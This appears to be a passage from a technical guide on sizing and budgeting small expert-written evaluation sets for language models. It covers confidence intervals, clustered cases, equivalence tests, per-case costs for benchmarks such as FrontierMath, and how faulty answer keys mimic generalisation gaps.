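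The expert's text can differ more from the generated text if the generator and the expert both write from a *shared brief* and the expert never sees the generated text. For a contract clause, the brief might give the type of contract, the party proposing the change, the right the other party loses, and the correct label. The expert then chooses the wording and where in the clause to put the trap. Because the two texts have less in common, *r* will be lower. A more detailed brief raises *r* but leaves less for the expert to contribute.

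*What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* used a similar design. People and GPT-4 Turbo wrote questions about the same Wikipedia passages, with the same guidelines for what made a question valid. On average, five models scored about 21 points higher on the generated questions in DROP, a test of reasoning about quantities, and about 7 points higher in CondaQA, a test of reasoning about negation. However, the people who wrote DROP also had to write questions that an older reading-comprehension model failed to answer. GPT-4 Turbo did not, so part of the 21 points could come from this extra requirement rather than from whether a person or a model wrote the questions.

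The effect can be much smaller when only part of a case changes. *TaxoBench* (2026) tests whether AI research agents can organise scientific papers as experts do in survey articles. For some of its tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote summaries to help the agents. As a check, researchers in each field wrote replacements by hand for all 72 surveys. The average score over six models changed by at most 0.75 points on one measure of how well the result matched the experts' organisation. This suggests that using model-written summaries had little effect on that measure, but the papers and the reference answers were the same in both versions.

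Matching has another limitation that no brief can remove. When both versions describe the same situation, the gap reflects only differences in how the generator and the expert write about it, but Odunlami and colleagues' theorem concerned real inputs that the generator never reaches. If the generator supplies the briefs, the matched set leaves those situations out. If experts supply them, the generator has to write about situations it wouldn't have produced unprompted, so its versions no longer represent the training data. In both cases the matched gap probably understates the fall in performance on real work. It would be sensible to have specialists write some of the cases without a brief and to report the score on those separately.

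### Matched categories are not matched cases

*Syn-STARTS* (Hagiwara, Nonaka and colleagues, 2025) matched generated test sets to an expert-written one by category. The categories come from START, a procedure for sorting disaster victims into four groups according to their breathing, circulation and consciousness. The expert-written set was an existing benchmark of 54 short descriptions of adult patients, taken from training materials. Hagiwara and colleagues had a Llama model write 2,000 more, then drew ten sets of 54 with the same number of patients in each group as the benchmark. No generated patient corresponds to a particular expert-written one.

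They called the generated sets a high-fidelity proxy for the expert-written one, because the scores of six models on the two kinds of set had a correlation of 0.92. This is a correlation between models, not the correlation between versions of a case that determines whether matching is worthwhile. It also reveals nothing about the size of the gap:

| Model | Expert-written descriptions | Generated descriptions | Gap |
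|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 29% | 21% | −8 points |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 57% | 58% | 1 point |
| GPT-3.5 | 57% | 85% | 28 points |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 64% | 86% | 22 points |
| Claude Opus 4 | 66% | 92% | 26 points |
| GPT-4 | 72% | 85% | 13 points |

With 54 expert-written cases, each gap has a standard error of 6 to 7 points, so four of the six gaps are significant, though GPT-4's only barely. The high correlation depends heavily on one weak model, Mistral 7B, and falls to 0.55 without it.

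The gaps probably arose because the generated patients were easier to classify. Training on synthetic data can't have caused them, because Hagiwara and colleagues had not trained any of these models on the generated descriptions. The prompt told Llama to include the vital signs that justified the category, and an automatic check discarded descriptions that disagreed with them. The generated sets also used fewer distinct words, about 187 each compared with 310 in the expert-written set. Yet three doctors who saw a generated patient and an expert-written one side by side couldn't tell which was generated. A developer who had trained a model on these cases and then found a gap of 26 points might easily have blamed the training, but testing a reference model that hadn't been trained on them would have shown that the gap was already there.

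Matching by category controls the label mix, which could have hidden a ten-point gap in the seizure letters, but it leaves the difficulty of individual cases to chance. A study by Wei and colleagues suggests that this loses information. They tested 44 image classifiers on digitally corrupted photographs and on new photographs of the same images shown on a screen or in print. A classifier's results on the corrupted versions of an image helped predict whether it would fail on the new photograph. The predictions got worse when Wei and colleagues swapped those results between images of the same class.

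*EnterpriseRAG* (2026), a benchmark for models that work with imperfect business documents, compares 27 natural cases of conflicting information with 282 synthetic ones. On average, its 13 models recognised the conflict in 36.0% of the natural cases and 32.2% of the synthetic ones. A paired test found no significant difference, and *EnterpriseRAG* interprets this to mean that the synthetic cases successfully replicate the difficulty of the natural ones. But the test compared each model's two overall scores, so it leaves out the uncertainty from having only 27 natural cases. For one model that answers each case once, the minimum detectable gap would be about 27 points.

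### The price of adapting a case

Hisada and colleagues paid physicians about 860,000 yen for 80 cases, one of which they later dropped. That is about 11,000 yen per case, or around $70 at 150 yen to the dollar. They planned an hour of physicians' time per case: 30 minutes for the specialist and 15 for each of two reviewers. They don't report how long the work took. The total excludes the work of the research team, which settled every disagreement in a final review. Using commercial language models for the answers and grading cost about $60 more.

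This is the price of adapting an existing case. The specialist began with a complete consultation, about 13 criteria from HealthBench's physicians, and a draft with sources for the changes. Someone writing from a short brief would have to invent the consultation, decide what a good answer must contain and assign the points, which would probably take more than half an hour. So 11,000 yen is best treated as a minimum for a new clinical case with the same amount of review.

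A strong correlation is worth paying for even at that price. With Gao and colleagues' method and a correlation of 0.7, detecting a ten-point gap takes 62 fewer expert cases than the unmatched design, which saves about 680,000 yen. With a correlation of 0.3, it takes only 11 fewer and saves about 120,000 yen, and preparing 115 good briefs could easily cost more than that.

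## Tests of 20 to 100 cases: error bars, related cases and null results

The minimum detectable gaps calculated so far assume that the sampling error in a score is normally distributed and that the cases are unrelated. Both assumptions often fail in tests of 20 to 100 cases. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual error bars are unsuitable for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, and recommend replacements that take one or two lines of code.

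### Why the usual interval fails

The usual 95% interval relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which the average of many independent results is approximately normally distributed. With few results, the approximation can be poor. The standard error is also only an estimate, and because it depends on *s*(1 − *s*), it shrinks to zero as the observed score approaches 0 or 100%.

Bowyer and colleagues illustrate this with a 20-question test from LangChain, which makes software for building applications on language models. The models had to spell out strings of letters by calling 26 tools, one for each letter. Some of the usual intervals extended below 0% or above 100%, and others had no width. With 20 questions, the interval passes 100% for any model that gets 17, 18 or 19 right. A model that gets all 20 right has a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that it is certain never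 to fail. The same faults appeared in results on 15 problems from a mathematics competition.

To measure how often the intervals are wrong, the researchers simulated tests with known true scores. They drew 100 true scores evenly from the range between 0 and 100%. For each score, they generated 200 tests of each size (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), which made 80,000 tests, and they repeated the whole exercise five times. A 95% interval should contain the true score in 95% of tests. With 100 questions, the usual interval did so in only 92.5%, so it missed the true score in 7.5% of tests instead of 5%. It did worse on smaller tests. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed results, also fell short of 95%. When a model answers every question correctly, every resample is also perfect, so the bootstrap interval has zero width.

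These figures average over all true scores, and the problem is worst near the ends of the scale, where a good model's score is likely to be. If a model scores 90% on synthetic-style inputs and has no gap, the usual interval from a test of 30 expert-written cases excludes 90% about 19% of the time. Nearly all of those errors occur when the model gets 29 or 30 cases right, which makes the interval very narrow. The developer would then conclude that the model does significantly better on the experts' cases than on synthetic ones.

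### The Wilson and Beta-Bernoulli intervals

For a single model's score, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either of two intervals. The *Wilson interval* contains every true score that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed one, where the standard error is the one that the true score would imply. For an observed score *s* on *n* cases, with *z* = 1.96, its limits are

$$\frac{s + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{s(1-s)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

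If a model gets 24 of 30 cases right, the Wilson interval is centred on 76.6% and extends 13.9 points either way, from about 63% to 90%. The usual interval runs from 66% to 94%. The Wilson interval is lower because a model with a true score of 95% is less likely to make six mistakes in 30 than one with a true score of 65%.

The *Beta-Bernoulli interval* is Bayesian and starts by treating every true score from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After *S* correct answers out of *n*, the true score follows a Beta(1 + *S*, 1 + *n* − *S*) distribution, and the interval is the middle 95% of it. For 24 out of 30 this again gives about 63% to 90%. For 20 out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100% and the Beta-Bernoulli interval from 84% to 99.9%, both much more sensible than an interval of zero width. The older Clopper-Pearson interval guarantees at least 95% coverage, but Bowyer and colleagues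 consider it wider than necessary; for 24 out of 30 it runs from 61% to 92%.

The choice of interval can change whether a tester reports a gap. If the model with 24 out of 30 had scored 94% on a large synthetic set, the usual interval would just include 94%, and the tester would report no significant gap. The other three intervals exclude it. A model with a true score of 94% would get 24 or fewer right less than 1% of the time, so a tester using the usual interval would miss fairly strong evidence of a gap.

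The Wilson interval can also reduce the number of cases needed to detect a gap. When the synthetic score is almost exact, checking whether the interval contains it means using the standard error at the synthetic score. The standard error is a quarter smaller at 90% than at 80%, so detecting a fall from 90% to 80% takes about 90 cases instead of the 126 calculated earlier. Planning for the larger number is still sensible, because expert-written cases are often related.

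### Intervals for gaps and for two models

Bowyer and colleagues recommend a method for estimating the gap between scores from two separate sets of questions. The tester draws a few thousand values from the Beta distribution for each score, subtracts one set of draws from the other, and takes the middle 95% of the differences. If a model gets 950 of 1,000 synthetic-style inputs and 24 of 30 expert-written cases right, the interval for the gap is roughly 4 to 32 points. The same draws give an interval for the odds ratio, which is more informative than a difference in points when one score is close to 100%.

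The draws also give the probability that one model is better than another. If model A gets 24 of 30 cases right and model B gets 20, the probability that A has the higher true score is about 87%, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −9 to 34 percentage points. A manager choosing between them may find the 87% more useful than being told that the difference isn't significant. The 87% depends on the assumption that all true scores were equally likely beforehand, which matters more when there are fewer cases.

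That calculation ignores that both models answered the same cases. Bowyer and colleagues therefore recommend a paired Bayesian method, which estimates how strongly the two models' results are correlated, but they consider the unpaired Bayesian calculation a reasonable substitute that is easier to run. In their simulations of small paired tests, the usual paired interval and the bootstrap interval both contained the true difference much less often than they should. A tester who only wants to know whether the difference is significant can use the exact McNemar test.

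### Related cases

These intervals, apart from one discussed below, treat the cases as unrelated. But a lawyer who writes 20 clauses will probably reuse the same kinds of trap and keep to a similar difficulty. If a model fails on one of her clauses, it is more likely to fail on the next, so her twentieth clause gives less new information than the first clause by someone else. Cases built from one template and questions about one document are related in the same way.

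The usual measure of this is the *intraclass correlation*, *ρ*, which is the correlation between a model's scores on two cases from the same source. If each source supplies *m* cases, the variance of the average score is larger than for unrelated cases by a factor called the *design effect*:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

The *effective number of cases* is the actual number divided by the design effect. Suppose five authors write 20 cases each and *ρ* is 0.05. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.05, or 1.95, so the 100 cases give only as much precision as about 51 unrelated ones. For a model that scores 80%, the minimum detectable gap rises from 11.2 points to 15.6. The effective number depends heavily on how many authors share the work:

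| Authors of 100 cases | *ρ* = 0.01 | *ρ* = 0.05 | *ρ* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, writing 20 each | 84 | 51 | 21 |
| 20, writing 5 each | 96 | 83 | 56 |
| 50, writing 2 each | 99 | 95 | 83 |

If *ρ* is 0.05, another 100 cases from the same five authors would raise the effective number from 51 to only 68, while 100 cases from five new authors would double it to about 103. The effective number could not exceed 5/*ρ*, or 100, however many cases the original five wrote.

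The value of 0.05 is an assumption. Measured values for other kinds of source range from nearly zero to nearly one. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) estimated *ρ* at 0.74 for problems from the same GSM-Symbolic template. Across draws of 100 problems, the standard deviation of a small mathematics model's score was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks from 12 software repositories, *ρ* was 0.037. Specialists who write separate cases are probably more like repositories than templates, but if a specialist writes one case and then nine variants of it, the ten cases are like problems from a single template.

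Much of the correlation within repositories came from differences in task difficulty. After Qiu adjusted for how many other systems solved each task, *ρ* fell to 0.012. A developer may therefore reduce *ρ* by asking every author for the same mix of easy and hard cases.

Miller calculated standard errors with and without allowing for related questions, using results from Anthropic's models on three public tests. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, allowing for shared passages made the standard error 3.05 times as large. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which translates each mathematics problem into several languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, a reading test with only three or four questions per passage. Squaring these ratios gives design effects of about 9.3, 3.5 and 1.2, so DROP's 9,622 questions give about the same precision as 1,000 unrelated ones.

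*DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of industrial maintenance advice, is an extreme case, with about 45 questions derived from each rule. Its *ρ* is about 0.9 and its design effect about 40, which leaves an effective number of only 127 to 133 questions. Accounting for this widens the interval for a model that scores 75% from ±1.2 points to ±7.5.

Repeated measurements of one task are related too. Lamberti (2026), in *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost*, compared two ways of giving a model feedback on code. Each model attempted 36 tasks 13 times with each kind of feedback, which made 468 pairs of results per model. The design effects ranged from 2.4 to 12.4, depending on the model and the outcome. For the length of one Claude model's answers, the 468 pairs carried as much information as about 45 independent pairs. Lamberti had planned the study as if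 every pair were independent, then abandoned that calculation and based the tests on the 36 task averages. The tasks themselves were also closely related, because they were generated from templates and repeated the same few types of flaw.

The criteria within one case also form a group. The adapted version of JHealthBench-L has 79 cases and 1,022 criteria. If *ρ* between verdicts on the same case were 0.2, the design effect would be about 3.4, and the 1,022 verdicts would give about as much information as 300 unrelated ones. The benchmark averages the criteria into one score per case, which avoids having to estimate *ρ*, although the cases may still share an author.

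For a paired comparison of two models, the relevant *ρ* is the correlation between the differences in their scores. It is often smaller, because an author's unusually hard cases affect both models. But even a tiny *ρ* matters when the groups are large. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared adjacently ranked models on MMLU-Pro, whose 14 subjects contain about 859 questions each. At that size, a *ρ* of 0.001 almost doubles the variance. When the analysis accounted for the grouping by subject, the number of comparisons the test couldn't resolve rose from four out of nine to six.

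### When there are only a few authors

The standard correction is the *clustered standard error*, which Miller recommends for related questions. If *G* authors write equal numbers of cases, author *c* has an average score of *s̄*_c, and the overall average is *s̄*, it comes to

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{G}\sqrt{\sum_c (\bar{s}_c - \bar{s})^2}$$

This formula uses only each author's average, so five authors provide five numbers for estimating the uncertainty, however many cases they write. Suppose the model's averages on five sets of 20 cases are 90%, 85%, 80%, 75% and 70%. The clustered standard error is 3.2 points, while the usual formula for 100 unrelated cases gives 4.0. The clustered figure is smaller because the five averages happened to differ less than chance alone would typically make them, not because sharing authors makes the result more precise.

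The formula also tends to underestimate, because it measures the spread of the averages around their own mean instead of around the unknown true score. With five authors, the estimated variance is on average a fifth too small. Using that estimate with the usual multiplier of 1.96 produces false alarms in about 15% of tests instead of 5%, if the authors' averages are roughly normally distributed.

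Qiu found the same weakness in a bootstrap that resamples whole sources. For sets of 40 programming tasks, the bootstrap's 95% intervals contained the true score 91% of the time with eight repositories, 82% with four and 53% with two. With one repository they never did, because every resample was identical. On GSM-Symbolic, the intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates.

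Treating each author's average as one observation avoids underestimating the uncertainty, but leaves the test with little power. Lamberti's main test randomly reverses the signs of the task differences and counts how often the average is at least as large as the observed one. With five authors there are 32 combinations of signs, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 6.25%, and the result cannot be significant at 5% even if every author's cases show a large gap. With six authors the smallest p-value is 3.1%, so significance is possible, but Lamberti calculates that an effect must be 1.42 standard deviations for the test to have 80% power to detect it. That is about 3.5 standard errors, compared with 2.8 in a large test. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide for empirical researchers, recommends including the wild cluster bootstrap in most analyses of grouped data because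 it is often more reliable than the standard formula.

Another remedy is to estimate *ρ* from earlier results outside the test, as Qiu did, and multiply the width of the usual interval by the square root of the design effect. This raised coverage to 93–98% on the GSM-Symbolic sets drawn from few templates, and to 94% or 95% on the programming tasks. On SWE-bench, results from three earlier systems were nearly as useful as results from ten. Without earlier results, Qiu advises a pilot with several problems from each of at least 15 sources. A developer who can afford 15 authors for a pilot should probably have them write the test instead. The estimate also has to suit the model being tested, because *ρ* on the programming tasks ranged from 0.007 to 0.073 across systems.

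Bowyer and colleagues use a Bayesian model in which each group of questions has its own success rate. In their simulations, it was the only method that achieved the right coverage for related questions at every test size. But the simulated data came from the model's own assumptions, which include very strong correlation within groups. Under their starting distribution, *ρ* averages about 0.6 and has only about a 1 in 8,000 chance of being below 0.1. That could suit several questions about one passage. When cases are grouped by author, *ρ* may be near 0.05, and a tester should replace the starting distribution because five authors provide too little data to outweigh it.

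### What a null result allows

A follow-up to the code-feedback experiment used only 18 tasks. Lamberti found that one model's share of correct answers was 27.6 percentage points higher with more detailed wording, but the difference was not statistically significant. The minimum detectable effect was 34.9 points, so the experiment could neither establish nor rule out an effect of that size. Lamberti reports the result as an estimate with an interval and writes that such a result "is not evidence of no effect".

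The confidence interval around a null result is more useful than the bare finding that the gap is not significant, because its upper end shows how large a gap could still exist. The best contract classifier had a gap of 1.2 points on 430 real revisions, with a standard error of about 1.74. At a one-sided 5% level, the upper limit on the gap is 1.2 + 1.645 × 1.74, or about 4.1 points. That would satisfy a legal department that can tolerate a gap of up to five points. But most of the revisions came from 20 contracts. With 20 groups of equal size and a *ρ* of 0.05, the standard error rises to about 2.5 points and the upper limit to 5.3, so the department can no longer be confident that the gap is within its tolerance.

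The department has to choose its limit before it sees the result. Otherwise it could call any gap acceptable by setting the limit just above the interval. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a study of what happens when the model used as a grader changes, set no limits in advance. It therefore doesn't claim equivalence, and presents the limits calculated from its data only as a record of which effects the data exclude. One replication with 33 measurements excluded only effects above 0.43 standard deviations, and the study describes that result as inconclusive.

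Such limits are rare. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) examined 16 claims that a compressed language model was equivalent to the original. Nobody making these claims had stated in advance how small the difference between the models had to be for them to count as equivalent.

### Ruling out a gap above a limit

To rule out a gap above a limit *L*, the tester reverses the usual test. The starting assumption is that the gap is at least *L*, and the data have to refute it. If the synthetic score is nearly exact and the true gap is *g*, the number of cases required at a one-sided 5% level with 80% power is approximately

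$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2 \, p_e(1-p_e)}{(L-g)^2}$$

where *p*ₑ is the model's true score on expert-written cases. This adapts the formula that Singh uses for compressed models. If the model scores 90% on both kinds of input, so that *g* is zero, about 56 cases rule out a gap of ten points and about 223 rule out a gap of five.

The formula is one-sided, which suits a developer who is only worried about a loss. Singh also uses it to plan tests that must rule out a difference in either direction. Those tests have only 60% power when the true difference is zero, because they can fail by chance in either direction. Restoring 80% power takes about 39% more cases.

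Even for the one-sided test, 56 cases are too few if the tester wants the false-assurance rate to be 5%. This is the same problem that Bowyer and colleagues found in ordinary intervals. With the usual standard error, a model passes if it gets at least 49 of the 56 cases right. A model whose true score is only 80%, and which therefore has a ten-point gap, would do that about 10% of the time. The Wilson interval corrects this by using the larger standard error at 80%, but it needs more cases. The table gives approximate numbers for a model that scores 90% on synthetic-style inputs:

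| True gap | Rule out 10 points, usual interval | Rule out 10 points, Wilson | Rule out 5 points, usual interval | Rule out 5 points, Wilson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 56 | 83 | 223 | 282 |
| 1 point | 75 | 105 | 378 | 452 |
| 2 points | 102 | 136 | 725 | 823 |

The tester calculates a 90% Wilson interval (*z* = 1.645) and checks that all of it lies above 80%. With 83 cases, the model has to get at least 73 right to pass. The lower rows of the table matter because a model trained on synthetic data will rarely have a gap of exactly zero. If the true gap is two points, ruling out a gap of five points takes nearly three times as many cases as it would with no gap.

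The same approach works for comparing two models on the same cases, where the variance of the per-case difference in score is roughly the share of cases on which they disagree. If they disagree on 20% and are equally good, about 124 cases can show that the new model is less than ten points worse than the old one. In Singh's example, two compressed versions of a model scored within 0.6 points of each other on 1,000 mathematics problems but disagreed on almost 18% of them.

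A gap can be statistically significant and still small enough to accept. *NOLLI* (2026), a collection of puzzles in English and Korean, set a limit of ten points for the difference between the two languages. All 12 models that scored well enough for a comparison stayed within it. On a subset of 900 matched puzzles, four of these models showed a significant difference, but none larger than 4.8 points.

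Related cases also raise the numbers in the table. If *ρ* is 0.05, reaching an effective number of 83 takes 100 cases from 20 authors, 135 from ten or about 460 from five. Ruling out a five-point gap takes an effective number of 282 even if the true gap is zero. Thirty authors could reach that with about 505 cases, but five authors never could, because their effective number can't exceed 100.

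## FrontierMath and other expert-written sets: price per case and the cost of errors

Detecting a ten-point gap takes about 126 expert-written cases, and ruling one out takes at least 83. Published prices per case run from a few dollars to several thousand, partly because some are fees, some are prizes and some cover a whole project. Cases bought at a low price can also have wrong answer keys, which lower the model's score on the expert cases and make a gap appear where there is none. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI, shows both how much experts charge and how many errors can remain after expert review.

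### What one accepted case costs

A developer pays for every draft but can test only on the accepted ones. The cost of an accepted case is therefore

$$\text{cost per accepted case} = \frac{h_a r_a + h_r r_r + m}{q}$$

where *h*ₐ and *r*ₐ are the author's hours per draft and hourly rate, *h*ᵣ and *r*ᵣ are the reviewer's, *m* is the cost of management per draft, and *q* is the share of drafts accepted.

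Suppose a lawyer takes two hours to write a contract clause with its answer and explanation, and a second lawyer takes an hour to review it. Both charge $120 an hour, and recruitment, contracts and final checks add $40 per draft, so each draft costs $400. If 57% of drafts are accepted, as in GSM1k, each accepted case costs about $700, and 126 of them cost about $88,000. The first lawyer's $240 fee for writing a draft is only about a third of the cost per accepted case. If 80% of drafts were accepted, the cost would fall to $500 per case.

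The formula includes a full review for every draft, so it slightly overstates the cost if reviewers reject some drafts at a glance. If they send weak drafts back for repair instead of discarding them, *q* approaches 100% but the hours per draft rise.

### What Epoch AI paid for FrontierMath

The fees appear in an undated job posting from Epoch AI, *Question Writer, Math Benchmark (Contractor)*. The posting doesn't name FrontierMath, but the description fits it. Epoch AI wanted authors with at least a PhD-level background in mathematics and offered from $300 for the easiest acceptable question up to $1,000 for the hardest. Full-time authors would also get $2,000 a month, and each was expected to contribute 30 to 100 questions over a project of four to six months. For an author who stayed for the whole project, the monthly payment adds $80 to $400 per question.

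Epoch AI estimated that a full-time author would earn about $10,000 a month. An author who wrote 65 questions in five months, the midpoints of the two ranges, would earn about $770 per question. This pay also covered reviewing other authors' questions, so it includes part of the review cost in the formula.

An outside commenter used the posted rates to estimate that the whole project, including a project lead and overheads, would cost $400,000 to $2 million. The estimate assumed about 1,000 problems, but FrontierMath had 350 before its 2026 revision. With 350 problems, the same assumptions give about $205,000 to $1.2 million, or roughly $590 to $3,500 per problem. The top of that range is doubtful because it includes monthly payments to 60 full-time authors, who would have written only about six problems each. Even the low end, $590, is nearly twice the $300 fee it assumes, so a developer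 who budgets only for authors' fees could run out of money halfway through.

Scientific American reported in 2025 that a mathematician would receive $7,500 for each problem in Tier 4, the hardest group, that OpenAI's o4-mini model could not solve. Mathematicians did not earn this reward for the work they put into problems that the model solved.

Checking the answers also takes specialist work. For a related project on unsolved problems, Epoch AI says its main cost is paying mathematicians, because the problems and the programs that check solutions take a lot of labour. A legal or medical test may need a scoring guide that takes just as much work.

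### Fees, prizes and whole projects

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions in over 100 subjects, had a prize pool of $500,000. That averages $200 per question, which understates what it would cost to commission one. According to Epoch AI, nearly 1,000 specialists competed for the money, and each question had to be too hard for leading language models and then pass two rounds of expert review. The average excludes the reviewers' time and the time spent on rejected questions. Contributors may also have valued the recognition more than the money.

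Another misleading figure is the $2 million often quoted for CUAD, a 2021 set of 510 commercial contracts in which legal annotators marked important clauses. That works out at about $3,900 per contract. The $2 million is an estimate of what the work would have cost at $500 an hour rather than what was spent, and it covers labelling existing contracts, not writing new ones.

At the other extreme, *LexPilot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports spending $2,030 on human work for a benchmark built from 432 Chinese civil judgments, or about $4.70 per judgment. Two legal experts were paid $15 an hour for 98 hours, and undergraduates were paid $7 an hour for a preliminary study. The benchmark was cheap mainly because a DeepSeek model wrote the consultations in which a client describes each case to a lawyer. The experts spent about 12 minutes writing each of 72 sample consultations to guide the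 model, then corrected its output.

That correction took 24 hours in all, or a little over three minutes per judgment. In that time, an expert had to check the extracted facts, two generated consultations and the removal of personal details. LexPilot's price is therefore the cost of reviewing generated cases quickly, and is almost no help in estimating the price of independent cases.

FrontierCode required far more work per case. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), an announcement from the software company Cognition, describes 150 programming tasks written by more than 20 maintainers of open-source projects, who spent over 40 hours on each task, or at least 6,000 hours in total. The announcement gives no rate of pay, but one platform has advertised $90 to $150 an hour for specialists in the version-control system Git. At that rate, each task would cost at least $3,600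 to $6,000.

The table keeps these kinds of price apart. The figures per case are averages or calculations, and the amounts are not adjusted for inflation.

| Set and date | What the figure covers | Amount | Per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, about 2024 | Authors' fees, including some review | $300–$1,000 a problem plus $2,000 a month | $380–$1,400 |
| JHealthBench-L, 2026 | Physicians' fees for adapting cases | 860,000 yen for 80 cases | about $70 |
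| FrontierMath Tier 4, 2025 | Reward for defeating o4-mini | $7,500 a problem | $7,500 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, 2024–25 | Prize pool | $500,000 for 2,500 questions | $200 |
| GSM1k, 2024 | All annotators' pay, including discarded drafts | $180,000 for 1,205 problems | $149 |
| LexPilot, 2026 | All annotators' pay, mostly for review | $2,030 for 432 judgments | $4.70 |
| FrontierMath, outside estimate | Whole project | $400,000–$2 million for an assumed 1,000 problems | $400–$2,000 |
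| CUAD, 2021 | Estimated value of legal labelling | about $2 million for 510 contracts | $3,900 |
| FrontierCode, 2026 | Maintainers' time, priced at $90–$150 an hour | over 40 hours a task | at least $3,600–$6,000 |

### Hourly rates in 2025 and 2026

For a new test, it is safer to start from hourly rates and estimate the hours from a pilot. Mercor, a company that hires professionals to produce and grade material for AI developers, advertises its rates. *Is Mercor the Future of the (White Collar) Gig Economy?*, an article from around the end of 2025, quotes several listings:

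| Specialist | Pay per hour |
|---|---|
| US physicians and physician assistants, for a survey of 30 to 45 minutes | $200 |
| Finance experts | $150 |
| Git specialists | $90–$150 |
| Biology PhDs with laboratory experience | $60–$80 |
| Basketball experts | $45–$70 |
| General data labellers | $21, later $16 |

These are the contractors' rates. The developer pays more because Mercor keeps a margin. The listings don't include lawyers, so the $120 in the worked example is an assumption within the range for other professionals. The hourly rate in the headline of Advisor Perspectives' 2026 column *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* is five times the highest rate in the table, and a developer shouldn't plan on it without knowing what the work involves.

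Pay varies by field mainly because specialists have different alternative uses for their time. A physician who writes test cases gives up an hour that a hospital would pay well for, while a basketball fan may give up an hour of leisure. Pay also depends on how many people can do the work. According to Scientific American, only a small group of people in the world can write Tier 4 problems, which helps to explain the $7,500 reward.

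The expert's country makes an even larger difference to pay. LexPilot's two experts had master's degrees in law and earned $15 an hour in China, a tenth of what Mercor offered finance experts. Many of Mercor's projects, though, accept only people in the US, Canada, the UK or similar countries. A developer can look abroad for cheaper mathematicians, but experts in contract law or emergency medicine have to know the rules of the country where people will use the model, which largely determines their price.

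Short tasks can pay high hourly rates because the specialist has to apply, pass checks and learn the instructions for very little work. The 45-minute physicians' survey paid $100 to $150 in total, but a difficult clinical case would probably take longer to write and document. Long projects can pay less per hour. Mercor replaced one labelling project with a nearly identical one and cut the hourly rate from $21 to $16, citing steadier work and a higher limit on hours. The workers felt they had little choice, so this is weak evidence that specialists would accept the same trade.

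Prizes can attract people at rates they would refuse as ordinary pay. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath competition* guaranteed participants $150 for solving problems for four and a half hours, or about $33 an hour, and split another $10,000 among the top performers. But a hospital that needs 200 cases by a fixed date can't rely on a contest to supply them.

### How many FrontierMath problems had errors

Epoch AI's estimate of the error rate rose as its checks improved. Expert mathematicians reviewed every problem for correctness and ambiguity. Epoch AI then arranged second reviews of a random sample and found errors in about one problem in 20. Its later analysis, *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, reports a known rate of uncorrected errors of 2% but conservatively assumes 10%.

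Epoch AI then checked the problems with the help of AI models. A May 2026 notice in its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that this review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. After people had examined the flags, the revised version addressed errors in 42% of the problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 of the original 50 and removed seven.

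If the earlier random sample was representative, the second reviewers found only about one in eight of the errors that the 2026 audit found. A sample audit counts only the errors its reviewers can find, so a low error rate may only mean that they missed the same things as the first reviewers. *FrontierMath Was Supposed to Be the Wall*, a commentary on the revision, attributes many of the errors to lost signs, answers off by one, and correct solutions copied wrongly into the checking code. It gives no counts, but a mathematician could easily miss such mistakes while following a sound argument.

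A second expert who solves the problem without seeing the answer would catch many of these errors. This was cheap for GSM1k, because people took about three and a half minutes to solve a school problem. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. Eight hours at $120 an hour would cost $960, almost as much as the highest fee for writing a question. Independent solutions are therefore most expensive for the cases that are hard enough to need an expert author.

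Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board after the revision, while the ranking of models stayed similar. Published scores for GPT-5.2 suggest how large the rise could be. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* gives the model 17% on the old Tier 4 at a very high reasoning setting, which corresponds to 8 of the 48 private problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* lists 32% on the revised Tier 4, which corresponds to 13 of 41.

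Removing seven problems can't explain the whole rise. Even if GPT-5.2 had failed all seven, eight correct answers out of 41 would be only 20%. The remaining 12 points must come from corrected problems or from differences between the two runs, which may not have used the same settings.

### How wrong keys create a gap

A *key error* is a wrong reference answer or a faulty scoring rule. Suppose a share *e* of the keys reject correct answers, and the model is as good at those cases as at the others. A model with true accuracy *p* then loses credit on a share *ep* of the test, so its measured accuracy is

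$$p - ep = p(1-e)$$

With 5% bad keys, a model that answers 90% of cases correctly scores 85.5%. The missing 4.5 points look exactly like a generalisation gap.

Bad keys lower a model's score in proportion to its accuracy, so they are hard to notice while models are weak. If all 19 of the faulty problems in the old Tier 4 rejected correct answers, *e* was 38%. A model that could solve 10% of the problems would have lost about four points, and one that could solve 88%, Claude Fable 5's score on the revised version, would have lost 33. A model that answered every problem correctly would have scored 62%. By the same formula, GPT-5.2, with a true score of 32%, would have scored about 20% on the old version. Its reported score was 17%, and with 48 problems chance could easily produce a difference of three points.

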